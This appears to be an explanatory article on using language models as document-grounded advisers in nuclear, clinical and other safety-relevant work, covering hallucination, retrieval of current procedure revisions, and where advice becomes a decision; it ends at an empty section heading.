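# Language Models as Advisers in Safety-Relevant Work: Approved Sources, Citations, Abstention and Human Authority

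## How a language model answers from documents, and the argument for keeping it to advice

An advisory system is a language model whose output informs a person and cannot by itself change a plant, a patient's treatment or an official record. Plants, hospitals and aviation offices use such systems to find procedures, summarise records and propose plans, but a person makes the decisions. The system's answers are meant to be based on approved sources, which are documents that the responsible organisation has authorised for the task. They are also meant to use the revision in force, which is the version of each document that applies at the time and place of the question.

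Consider an invented plant. Cooling pump P-12 needs a supply of water at its shaft seal, and the pressure of that seal water has fallen to 2.6 bar. The operator asks an advisory system whether the pump may keep running. Four passages in the plant's files bear on the question:

| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure OP-114, revision 7 | Withdrawn | Stop P-12 below 2.5 bar |
| Procedure OP-114, revision 8, step 4.2 | In force | Stop P-12 below 3.0 bar |
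| Procedure OP-114, revision 8, step 4.5 | In force | Start standby pump P-13 before stopping P-12 |
| Temporary Instruction TI-31 | In force | P-13 is out for repair; P-12 must keep running |

Under the withdrawn revision, P-12 may run because 2.6 is above 2.5. Under revision 8, it has to stop, but only after P-13 has started, and P-13 cannot start. P-12 keeps running under TI-31. No document establishes whether revision 8 or TI-31 takes precedence.

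### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and for any stretch of text it computes how probable each possible next token is. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$\hat p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n)=\prod_i \hat p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

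To answer a question, a language model selects a probable token, appends it to the text and repeats. Its selections depend on its parameters, which are numbers fixed during training, and on the prompt, which is the text supplied with the question. The maximum length of the prompt is called the context window. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) warn in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* that models use long prompts unevenly, so a document that fits in the window may still have no effect on the answer.

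Developers train these models in two stages. Pre-training fits the probabilities to a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then shifts them towards helpful replies that follow instructions. Sharpton and colleagues note that, as a side effect, it also shifts them towards agreement with the user. An operator who asks "P-12 can stay on, can't it?" therefore makes a yes more likely. The bare model never compares a sentence with the state of the world, either during training or while producing an answer.

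### Why the output can be fluent and false

The result is usually called hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post on the company's research, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Advisory work needs a stricter definition that covers any output presented as fact without support in the sources. If the model gives 3.0 bar as the stop limit without having revision 8 in its prompt, the number is correct but still a hallucination, because the operator cannot tell it from a lucky guess.

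Bad training data cause some of these errors, but clean data would not remove them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this by turning the model into a classifier. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$, and they assume that the training data come only from $V$. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors. If $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model generates, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

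$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The term $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the data, and ordinary pre-training pushes it towards zero. The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when a question has many wrong answers for every right one, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. So a model that cannot separate true statements from false ones will generate false ones at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges statements.

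A model can learn spelling and grammar from their patterns, but dates of birth follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues also show that the hallucination rate after pre-training is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The stop limit of one pump in one plant is much more like a birthday, because it is an arbitrary number that the training data contain once or, more probably, never.

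These bounds hold for models straight out of pre-training. Later training lowers the error rate, and could lower it further if developers did not choose models largely by accuracy, which counts "I don't know" as a failure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and has an error rate above three quarters, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains. Kalai and colleagues also tested a method in which a model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Wrong answers became rarer in all four of the leading late-2025 models they tried, but accuracy also fell, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who selects by accuracy would therefore reject the method.

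How much this matters in practice depends heavily on the model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models with the same questions about 200 made-up species names, using a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models still assigned the non-existent species to a category in 33.6% of 11,399 responses. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small open model.

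Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a program with a fixed table of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be of little use to an operator whose question was not in the table. Most document assistants aim for a compromise, taking the facts from an external collection and using the model to word the answer.

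### From documents to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding passages in a document collection and having the model answer from them. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for models that combine the memory in their parameters with an external store of text. They found the output more specific and more factual than that of a comparable model without the store. RAG also suits regulated workplaces because, when a procedure changes, someone can replace a file without retraining the model.

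*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes in unusual detail one such system, which answers questions about European drone regulation. The system's steps are typical enough to follow one by one as an example.

1. *Split.* The documents have to become passages, or chunks, short enough to search and to fit into a prompt. Immordino and colleagues did this by hand, with one chunk for each article or guidance item, because automatic splitting can separate a rule from its exception. A language model rewrote the tables as prose. They left the figures out altogether, which may suit a regulation but would lose a good deal of a plant manual.

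2. *Index.* An encoder, a smaller neural network, converts each chunk into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts of similar meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. The system measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Alongside this it keeps a word index, which scores a chunk by how often it contains the words of the question and gives rare words more weight. The word index matters for strings such as "P-12", which carry little meaning for an encoder.

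3. *Search.* The question goes through the same encoder, and the system pulls the 50 chunks with the closest vectors, then thins out near-duplicates. It merges this ranking with the one from the word index by giving each chunk a score of $1/(60+\text{rank})$ from each list and adding the two. A chunk that comes second in both lists gets $2/62 \approx 0.0323$ and narrowly beats one that comes first and fourth, with $1/61+1/64 \approx 0.0320$. Ten chunks survive. A slower program compares them with the question token by token and reorders them, and a cut-off drops those after a sharp fall in score.

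4. *Pass the hits to the model.* The system writes the surviving chunks into the prompt in ranked order, each with its identifier, up to about 12,000 characters. Fixed instructions accompany them: answer only from this material, cite it, and where it is insufficient, state what is missing.

5. *Generate.* The model continues the prompt as it would continue any other text, with a setting that keeps randomness low. The system stores the prompt and the list of chunks so that a reviewer can later reconstruct what the model had to work with.

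Other designs vary the order. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) also lists systems that edit a retrieved example, and "agentic" ones that chain several model calls or use one call to evaluate the output of another. In all of these designs, the answer can only be as good as the passages that reach the prompt.

For P-12, the search step already has a weakness. Revisions 7 and 8 of OP-114 would have almost identical wording and therefore almost identical vectors, and their cosine similarity to a query would not show that one of them is withdrawn. Somebody has to remove the old revision from the collection or mark it so that the search can exclude it.

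The generation step can also fail. The instruction to use only the supplied passages is more text in the prompt, so it makes a faithful answer more likely but cannot guarantee one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of one such failure, in which a pairing that was frequent in the training data can override the evidence in the prompt. If many pump manuals in the training data gave 2.5 bar as a limit, the model would be more likely to give that figure even with revision 8 in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues observe that when a search finds nothing useful, a model whose developers rewarded guessing still has the same incentive to guess. Sharpton and colleagues seem right to conclude that tools of this kind change which errors occur but do not eliminate errors.

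Results from the drone assistant support this, though the evidence is very thin. When questions used the wording of the regulation, the search ranked the correct chunk first every time, but the retrieved text fully supported only half of the answers. Immordino and colleagues tested just five chunks, with three phrasings of a question for each. Some of their percentages, such as 75% for a single phrasing, cannot come from five questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap between finding a passage and using it is still worth knowing about, because a buyer who sees only the search results would miss it.

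### Retrieval, summary, candidate plan

Advisory systems do three kinds of work, which differ in how much of the output the model composes. In retrieval, the system can show the operator the plant's own text, such as step 4.2 of revision 8 next to TI-31. In a summary, such as a handover note on a week of seal-pressure readings, the model writes the words, and its probabilities also determine what gets left out. A candidate plan is a proposed course of action that has no effect until an authorised person adopts it. For P-12, it might be to keep the pump running for now, watch the pressure and send the conflict between the two documents to someone who can resolve it. Each part of such a plan may have a source, but no approved document contains the combination.

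Experience outside plants suggests that the evidence also decreases in this order. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed language models used to run computer networks and cloud services in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They found comparatively strong evidence for systems that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence as systems come closer to changing a configuration. They also separate the capacity to propose a change from the capacity to execute it, so a system may draft a change request without permission to apply it. Advisory systems in physical plants, including the nuclear industry's assistant, make the same separation.

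### The argument for confinement

Neither training nor retrieval removes the errors, so the case for using language models in safety-relevant work has to rest on the safeguards around them.

1. The system uses only documents in force.
2. Those documents support every statement in its output.
3. The system abstains when evidence is missing or in conflict: it declines to answer all or part of the question, and gives the reason and the next step.
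4. Its output cannot take effect by itself.
5. The person who decides judges independently of that output.

Therefore, errors are caught before they do harm.

Designers think in much the same way. Immordino and colleagues restrict their assistant to authoritative sources, require support for each claim, and instruct the model to state gaps in the evidence. They don't allow it to make determinations on its own, and they leave responsibility with qualified assessors. They add that the system itself must enforce the limits of its role, since a written policy is not enough.

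The pump example shows why each premise is needed. If the system isn't restricted to documents in force, it can answer that 2.6 bar is acceptable and support this with an exact, correctly referenced quotation from revision 7. The drone assistant's prompt instructs the model to treat the supplied text as authoritative and not to update it. This rule is sensible, but it makes the people who maintain the collection solely responsible for keeping it current. If the system isn't required to support every statement, its answer might include a ten-minute grace period below 3.0 bar that appears in no document.

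Abstention deals with a different case, in which everything in the answer is true to its source. The system finds step 4.2, cites revision 8 correctly and returns "stop the pump", with no mention of TI-31. If that output could act on the plant, P-12 would stop with no standby pump to replace it. Because the system can only advise, the operator has a chance to look further. The operator may not do so, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself.

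The system can be expected to sometimes use a withdrawn document, go beyond its sources or answer when it should abstain, so the conclusion depends mainly on the last two premises, which are very different kinds of claim. One is that the output cannot take effect by itself. This depends on permissions and wiring, which an engineer can inspect, but it only guarantees that a person stands between the output and the pump, and a wrong instruction does the same damage if that person carries it out.

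The word "caught" in the conclusion therefore depends on the fifth premise, which requires an independent human authority, meaning a person with the power, information, time and skill to reach a decision without relying on the model's output. For P-12, this person must be able to open revision 8 and TI-31 without going through the system, have time to read them, and understand what low seal-water pressure does to a pump. They must also have the power to decide which of two valid instructions takes precedence. The operator who typed the question may not have that power.

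## What makes an output advice and not a decision

An output is advice if it has no effect until a person who is free to refuse it acts on it. This definition is based on effects because the label "decision support" does not distinguish advice from decisions. Vendors use it for products as different as a search box over regulations and a program that files incident reports without a person reading them.

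The easiest way to apply this definition is to ask what happens if nobody objects. The output was advice if the matter stays open until a person decides it. If a report closes, a case moves to another queue or a valve opens, the system has made a decision, and a person can only overrule it afterwards.

### Five grades of output

Outputs fall into five grades, according to how much of the judgement the model has already made by the time a person looks. For pump P-12 they might be:

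| Grade | What the system does | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Displays step 4.2 of revision 8 next to TI-31 | Nothing changes |
| Interpreting | States that step 4.2 applies, because 2.6 bar is below 3.0 | Nothing changes |
| Recommending | Proposes to keep P-12 running and call the shift supervisor | Nothing changes until somebody does it |
| Drafting for signature | Writes a deviation report for the supervisor to sign | After the signature every line stands, read or unread |
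| Sorting or routing | Files the low-pressure report as routine, for review in 30 days | The report waits 30 days |

When a system shows, interprets or recommends, the plant stays as it was if the operator doesn't respond. Not responding isn't necessarily safe, since P-12 keeps running at 2.6 bar while the operator reads. The test shows where the decision is made, but it doesn't measure whether the decision was good.

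A draft is harder to classify as advice or a decision. Formally it is advice, because a person signs it. But each line takes effect under the signer's name unless the signer notices a problem and objects. A one-page deviation report and a 200-page safety document have the same legal form, but the signer is much more likely to notice a mistake in the one-page report.

When a model sorts reports, the sorting takes effect before anyone reviews it. It also determines who can object, because a supervisor cannot dispute the category of a report they never receive. A wrong recommendation at least reaches the person who could reject it. Sorting can remain advice if the model only proposes a category and a person confirms each one, or if it only changes the order of a queue that someone still reads to the end.

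Even a search does some sorting, since it puts ten passages in the prompt and leaves out thousands. This differs from a decision because if the search leaves out TI-31, the document stays in force and in its folder, where an operator who knows of it can still open it.

### Assistants that search and cite

The most widely available nuclear system is near the top of the table. Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, announced on 18 August that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, was open to the whole North American fleet. Plants get access through their membership of three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One function answers plain-language questions with citations to source records. Another finds relevant events at other plants and lets the user ask follow-up questions about them.

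These answers draw mostly on general documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists regulatory guides, industry guidance, standards and technical reports. A station's own procedures and maintenance history are handled by Neutron, a separate product the company sells for use inside the plant. NIVA could therefore give the P-12 operator what the industry has learned about failing seals, but its sources would not include OP-114 or TI-31.

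Nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI this year and most have accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article says that neither NIVA nor the products of its competitor Nuclearn "go anywhere near power plant operations". Both give their output to humans. This supports the claim that NIVA's output cannot take effect by itself, but it doesn't show how often that output is right. Atomic Canyon's announcement follows a six-month pilot and includes praise from a utility and all three industry bodies, but it contains no error rate.

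A troubleshooting function, with a pilot planned for late 2026, will also move the product down the table. It will guide users through technical questions, which is much closer to recommending than searching past events is.

### Sorting condition reports

A system with no access to the controls may still do more than advise, because it can change an official record. Staff at nuclear plants write a condition report for every problem they notice. According to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, these reports cover anything from broken office chairs to leaks and broken piping, and experienced staff spend tens of hours sorting them by impact and priority. The sorting is part of the corrective action programme, through which a plant finds and fixes its own faults. EPRI's guidance on automating these programmes calls them a foundational block of nuclear safety culture and a heavy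 burden on personnel.

Nuclearn's product CAP AI categorizes condition reports and routes them to the people responsible. *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, a post by SJF Ventures, one of the company's investors, describes a case in which CAP AI and a related tool automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports with 99.95% accuracy, saving over 5,600 hours of engineering time. SJF does not name the plant or explain who determined the right answers.

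The figures for Nuclearn's reach are no firmer. SJF Ventures puts its customers at roughly half of the US fleet. *Automating 50.59s with AI*, a slide deck by Nuclearn's chief executive, Bradley Fox, on the US regulator's website, gives more than 65 reactors worldwide, while the IEEE Spectrum article gives "more than 65" US partners. All these figures come from the company or its investor, and only the order of magnitude seems reliable.

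By the test of effect, the system decided the roughly 33,000 automated reports, because its category stands if nobody objects. That figure is 87% of 38,000, so 5,600 hours comes to about ten minutes saved on each report. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk*, apparently a copy of a page from the company's website, assumes that screening a report by hand takes 15 minutes and that the software automates about half of them, well below 87%. The two sets of numbers may not describe the same plant, but a saving of ten minutes out of fifteen suggests that nobody repeated the judgement for most of these reports.

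That may be reasonable for office chairs, but the system's treatment of the rare report that seems to be about a chair and is really about a leak matters more. We can learn little about this from an accuracy of 99.95%. If the figure covers all 38,000 reports, the system made 19 errors. If only 19 of the reports had been significant, a program that marked every report as insignificant would also have scored 99.95%. A buyer needs to know what share of the significant reports the system missed.

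The consultancy ScottMadden argues that the important question is whether every condition report still needs to reach the screening committee. In its model, the software passes exceptions to people, but it also selects those exceptions and so decides which reports people see.

Fox's slides list tasks such as determining whether a plant must report an event to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and they put "determine" and "assist" in the same line. The slides mainly cover section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, which lets a plant make some changes without asking the NRC first. Plants determine whether the section applies, then screen the change, and then evaluate the few changes that remain. Fox estimates roughly a hundred applicability determinations and ten screenings for every full evaluation.

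Fox acknowledges that a simple approach works badly. When he gave a screening task to Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, it produced four screening questions. The industry's guidance has two, and the model had mixed in criteria from another stage. He instead splits an applicability determination into more than 20 steps and more than 80 model calls, with one agent acting as an independent verifier. Fox considers the applicability and screening stages deployable today. For full evaluations, he recommends the system only as a research aid, because they need context and engineering rigour that are hard to give a model.

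This ordering makes sense as engineering, but it raises a concern about errors that go unnoticed. A mistaken "no" at an early stage ends the inquiry before anyone does the evaluation, and the question never reaches the NRC. A specialist is much more likely to see a mistake in the full evaluation. If a qualified engineer reads and signs every early determination, the model has only drafted it. Without that review, the stages that are easiest to automate are also the ones where someone is least likely to object to an error.

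### Diagnosing alarms in real time

In July 2026, Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs, procedures and design documents. It helps engineers diagnose faults and separate nuisance alarms from real ones within minutes. The company says several plants already use it and have seen significant improvements in response time, but gives no figures. Because it reads live plant data, Equipment AI is somewhat closer to operations than the IEEE Spectrum article suggests, but reading sensor data does not let it control equipment.

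The table describes Equipment AI as interpreting and recommending. Its output is advice as long as the alarm stays on the screen until a person dismisses it. If staff let it suppress alarms it classifies as nuisances, it is sorting the alarms and making the decision itself.

The system's help is most useful when a person has the least time to check it. Suppose it tells the P-12 operator that the pressure sensor has drifted and the true value is 3.1 bar. If the operator has an hour, they can send someone to read the gauge at the pump. With only two minutes, they have to believe the diagnosis or ignore it without reviewing it.

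### A licence draft in one day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a test of drafting on a much larger scale. *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026) reports that Gordian, a tool from the start-up Everstar, converted a preliminary safety analysis for a high-temperature gas reactor into sections equivalent to an NRC licence application. The tool produced a 208-page draft and a list of information still missing for a full application. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports the department's claim that this took one day, while a team takes four to six weeks.

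These figures come from an agency that took part in the test and wants faster licensing. Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* adds that a human specialist checked the draft for accuracy, grammar and technical depth and found that it met professional standards. The list of gaps counts in the tool's favour because it shows the reader where to object. But the test covered a single document, and the task was to recast an analysis that engineers had already done.

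Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, reject the idea behind such projects. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) they argue that licensing is itself safety work. To write a safety case, engineers have to state what could go wrong, find evidence that the design copes with it and defend their reasoning before a regulator. The document records this work. A language model can produce the document without anyone having done the work, and the result may still look complete.

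Nuclearn's founders start from the opposite premise. In Nuclear Engineering International's *working smarter in nuclear*, they blame the industry's overstaffing on documentation and compliance rather than on safety or operations. One of them recalls a procedure that was sent back five times because a citation was one character off. The frustration is understandable, but confusing revision 7 of OP-114 with revision 8 is also a one-character error, and the revision determines whether P-12 may run at 2.6 bar.

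The industry replies to Khlaaf and Guerra's objection that experts review every draft. Stephen Streiffer, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that humans do the final validation, and that AI helps builders and regulators find gaps in a safety analysis. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents, estimates in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that it gets the work 70 to 90% of the way. The expert then has to examine the draft and remains responsible for it. Harter also makes the best argument for the practice, that time saved on drafting can go into developing and testing the safety measures.

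The reply holds only if someone reviews the draft carefully. At ten minutes a page, reading 208 pages takes about 35 hours, which is most of a working week. An engineer who spent six weeks on a draft also knows which paragraph on page 140 rests on a doubtful assumption, while a reviewer who receives the finished text must find it. Tomorrow's World Today cites a study by the National Reactor Innovation Center which suggests that such tools could halve both drafting and review cycles. If review time shrinks along with drafting time, the industry weakens the safeguard it appeals to.

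The strength of human review also depends on who is left to do it. More than 400 people have left the NRC since President Trump took office, according to a ProPublica analysis in Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, with heavy losses in reactor safety and among staff with ten or more years of experience. The applicant's own check of a draft may be as strong as before, but the NRC's later review has probably become weaker.

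On this point, Khlaaf and Guerra seem to have the stronger argument about new safety reasoning, and the industry about reformatting reasoning that already exists. The Energy Department's test mostly involved reformatting, which is a good reason not to cite it as evidence about new reasoning.

### Where the rules draw the line

Regulators also have to distinguish advice from decisions, and they do so in different ways. US law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

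The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. The FDA expects developers to describe the software's intended use, inputs, underlying logic and supporting data in terms the clinician can follow. Software for time-critical decisions remains outside the exemption because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review its output. Under the revision, the FDA now intends to tolerate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate.

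For the pump, the FDA's approach would favour an answer that displays step 4.2 and TI-31 over a bare "keep running". It would exclude the two-minute sensor diagnosis however good the display. This is a sensible line, but it concerns whether the user *can* review the basis, so a clinician who could check but never does still satisfies it.

The EU's AI Act looks at influence on the outcome. Its Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, among them safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 6(3), a listed system escapes that class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The article names four ways to qualify:

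- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider makes the judgement itself and must document it before putting the system on the market.

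Searching a file before an assessor reads it is clearly a preparatory task. For sorting, the Act and the test of effect can lead to different conclusions. A recital to the Act gives the classification of incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the vendor of a condition-report sorter could cite it. But a category influences the outcome if it determines whether an engineer ever sees a leak, so the example fits routine mail much better than reports in a corrective action programme.

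Providers have until 2 December 2027 to settle the matter for Annex III systems. The duties for these systems, including Article 14's human oversight requirement, were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, in force from 27 July, had postponed them to the December 2027 date and postponed the duties for AI in products under EU safety law to 2 August 2028.

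The view closest to the engineer's comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries. It covers the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes, and says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. The agencies want people to remain responsible for those decisions and AI systems to be able to fail without bringing down the process. They also favour designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI persistent access to it. Under such a design, Equipment AI could read the seal-water pressure but would have no network path to the pump. An inspector can check for a network connection more readily than for "material influence", though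 the principles are not binding.

Published evidence gives this caution some support. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They rated each study by how realistic its evidence was and by where responsibility passed from the model to a person or a controller. Only four studies reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use. They classed no study as ready for adoption now, three as near-term and 63 as research only.

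Neubauer and colleagues describe weaknesses that would matter in any plant. Fine-tuning raised one model's score on a fault-diagnosis benchmark from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but the model needed separate training for other types of equipment. A system of several cooperating models gave different recommendations from one run to the next. The researchers still think some limited roles deserve trials, including document-based support for operators and advisory interfaces around conventional controllers. Their review stops at March 2026 and leaves out commercial products without peer-reviewed studies, so it can't be used to judge NIVA or Nuclearn. It suggests, however, that sales have outpaced the published evidence.

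Some suppliers see advice as a first step. Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, quoted in POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*, recommends that power plants first use AI to make recommendations that engineers and operators validate, then move gradually to autonomous control, one control loop at a time. A plant that follows this plan must ask the question about silence again after every change, because the same model with the same screen may advise on one loop and control the next.

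## Finding the right passage in the revision in force

The argument for limiting language models to advice assumes that the system uses only documents in force. Somebody has to decide which documents those are and record the decision where a program can read it. Plants, hospitals and airlines did this for their staff long before language models existed, and they call it document control. An advisory system depends on those records, so any mistakes in them can affect its advice.

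### What document control records

A source is approved only for particular tasks. For example, the plant may approve the pump maker's catalogue for ordering seals but not for deciding whether P-12 can run. Even within the revision in force, the system has to find the governing passage, which is the text that settles the question, including its conditions and exceptions.

For P-12, the governing passage includes both step 4.2 and step 4.5, because step 4.5 adds a condition to stopping the pump. A search that returns only step 4.2 gives the operator an incomplete rule, even though it has found the right document. The search should also return TI-31, which contradicts the procedure, so that someone can see the contradiction and resolve it.

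The plant keeps a register with an entry for every revision. In early October 2026 the entries for P-12 might look like this:

| Entry | OP-114, revision 7 | OP-114, revision 8 | TI-31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of operations | Head of operations | Maintenance manager |
| Approved | 2 March 2023 | 11 May 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Effective from | 1 April 2023 | 1 June 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
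| Scope | P-12 and P-13 | P-12 and P-13 | P-12 and P-13 |
| End | Withdrawn 1 June 2026 | None set | When P-13 returns to service |

The owner is responsible for the content and starts any change. A different person approves it, so at least two people have read a limit before anyone uses it. The scope specifies the equipment, and often the site, because two sites may run the same pump under different limits. A withdrawn revision is no longer valid, and in a well-run plant someone also collects the paper copies.

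A revision takes effect some time after it is approved because staff need training and equipment may need changing first. Revision 8 was approved on 11 May, but revision 7 stayed in force until 1 June. A system that always used the newest approved text would have given the 3.0 bar limit three weeks early, perhaps before the new seals that limit requires were in place. *TimelyRAG* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its search method, which stores the date a document became available separately from the period its clause refers to, and gives priority to that period where there is one.

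The newest revision can also be the wrong one after it takes effect, if the question is about an earlier date. If an investigator asks whether an operator acted correctly on 14 April 2026, the answer depends on revision 7, the one in force that day. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) explains that a court judges a physician's alleged negligence by the knowledge valid when the physician acted, so a system that had only the latest guidance would reach an unrealistic conclusion. A plant therefore has to keep its withdrawn revisions, which is one reason they end up in search indexes.

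### Why similarity search cannot separate two revisions

Suppose the operator types "Can P-12 keep running at 2.6 bar?" In both revisions, step 4.2 has the same length, contains "P-12" and "bar" once each, and doesn't contain "2.6", so the word index gives the two versions the same score. The encoder can't separate them either, since their vectors are almost identical. Their order in the results therefore doesn't depend on which revision is in force.

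French tax law has the same structure. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of article 219 of the tax code, which has kept its number while its standard corporate tax rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. Successive versions often differ by a single rate or threshold, so their vectors are each other's nearest neighbours. Only the dates attached to the versions show which one applied in 2018.

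*GVD* (2026), which describes a method for managing versions in document collections, notes that a new revision of a guideline may add, remove or rephrase rules. The search can then tell the revisions apart, but it may rank the outdated one higher, because an operator who learned revision 7 will probably use its wording even after it has been replaced.

Thinning out near-duplicate passages can make this worse. The drone-regulation assistant of Immordino and colleagues does so by picking passages one at a time and penalising each candidate for resembling those already picked. This works well for a collection that holds one version of each rule. If the index held both revisions of OP-114, this method would tend to keep whichever it picked first, which could be revision 7, and push the other down the list.

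In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often ordinary search returns outdated text. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, extracted the facts that had changed and generated 96,124 questions about them. Their search engine held both current and old versions of the articles. For a sample of 10,000 questions, the first five results included a current document with the answer 87.1% of the time and an outdated one 88.4% of the time.

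Making the engine favour recent documents reduced the share of questions with outdated documents in the first five results to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with current ones to 70.2%. For a plant, the loss outweighs the gain, because this method ranks older documents lower and a ten-year-old procedure can still be in force.

### What an outdated passage does to the answer

If both revisions reach the prompt, the model may not answer from the current one, even when the documents are dated. Ouyang and colleagues tested models with prompts that included the current date, a "last modified" date for each document, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, answered about 93% of questions correctly when it had the right passage and a few irrelevant ones. With a single outdated passage next to the right one, it answered 83% correctly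 and gave a wrong or misleading answer to 10%. The accuracy of two smaller models fell by around 20 points.

Retrieving only an outdated passage did more harm than retrieving nothing useful. With no useful passage, the models tended to admit that they didn't know, but with only an outdated one they answered confidently and wrongly. The tests used 2024 models and Wikipedia facts, which are easier to date than plant procedures, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

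Outdated documents can mislead newer models too. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They first asked each model the question without any document. If the answer was right, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt and counted how often the answer became wrong. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from memory, but 74 of its 83 correct medical answers became wrong when the prompt included an outdated document.

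How often a model follows an outdated document depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt presented the document neutrally, it overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt added that the model should follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. With current documents, the models followed the text in 97 to 100% of trials. Document assistants need much the same instruction, because a model that overrules an approved procedure from memory is of no use in a plant, but the instruction also makes the model more likely to follow a superseded revision.

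*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the outcome for legal questions, where an answer can agree perfectly with the retrieved text and be completely wrong about the law on the date asked. P-12 is a worse case than the medical test because GPT-5.5 had the right answer in memory before the document displaced it, whereas nothing in a model's training would make 2.5 bar look doubtful.

Ahmed and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In 50 cases with a known changeover date, they kept the old evidence the same and changed only the date of the question. Dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

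The models only had to choose between two answers, which is easier than writing one. Even so, the result suggests that if the system shows the model a withdrawn text, perhaps for an investigation, the passage should carry the words "withdrawn on 1 June 2026" as well as its date of issue. This label can't be the main safeguard, because models in a separate experiment sometimes identified a document as superseded and followed it anyway.

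### Filtering on the register

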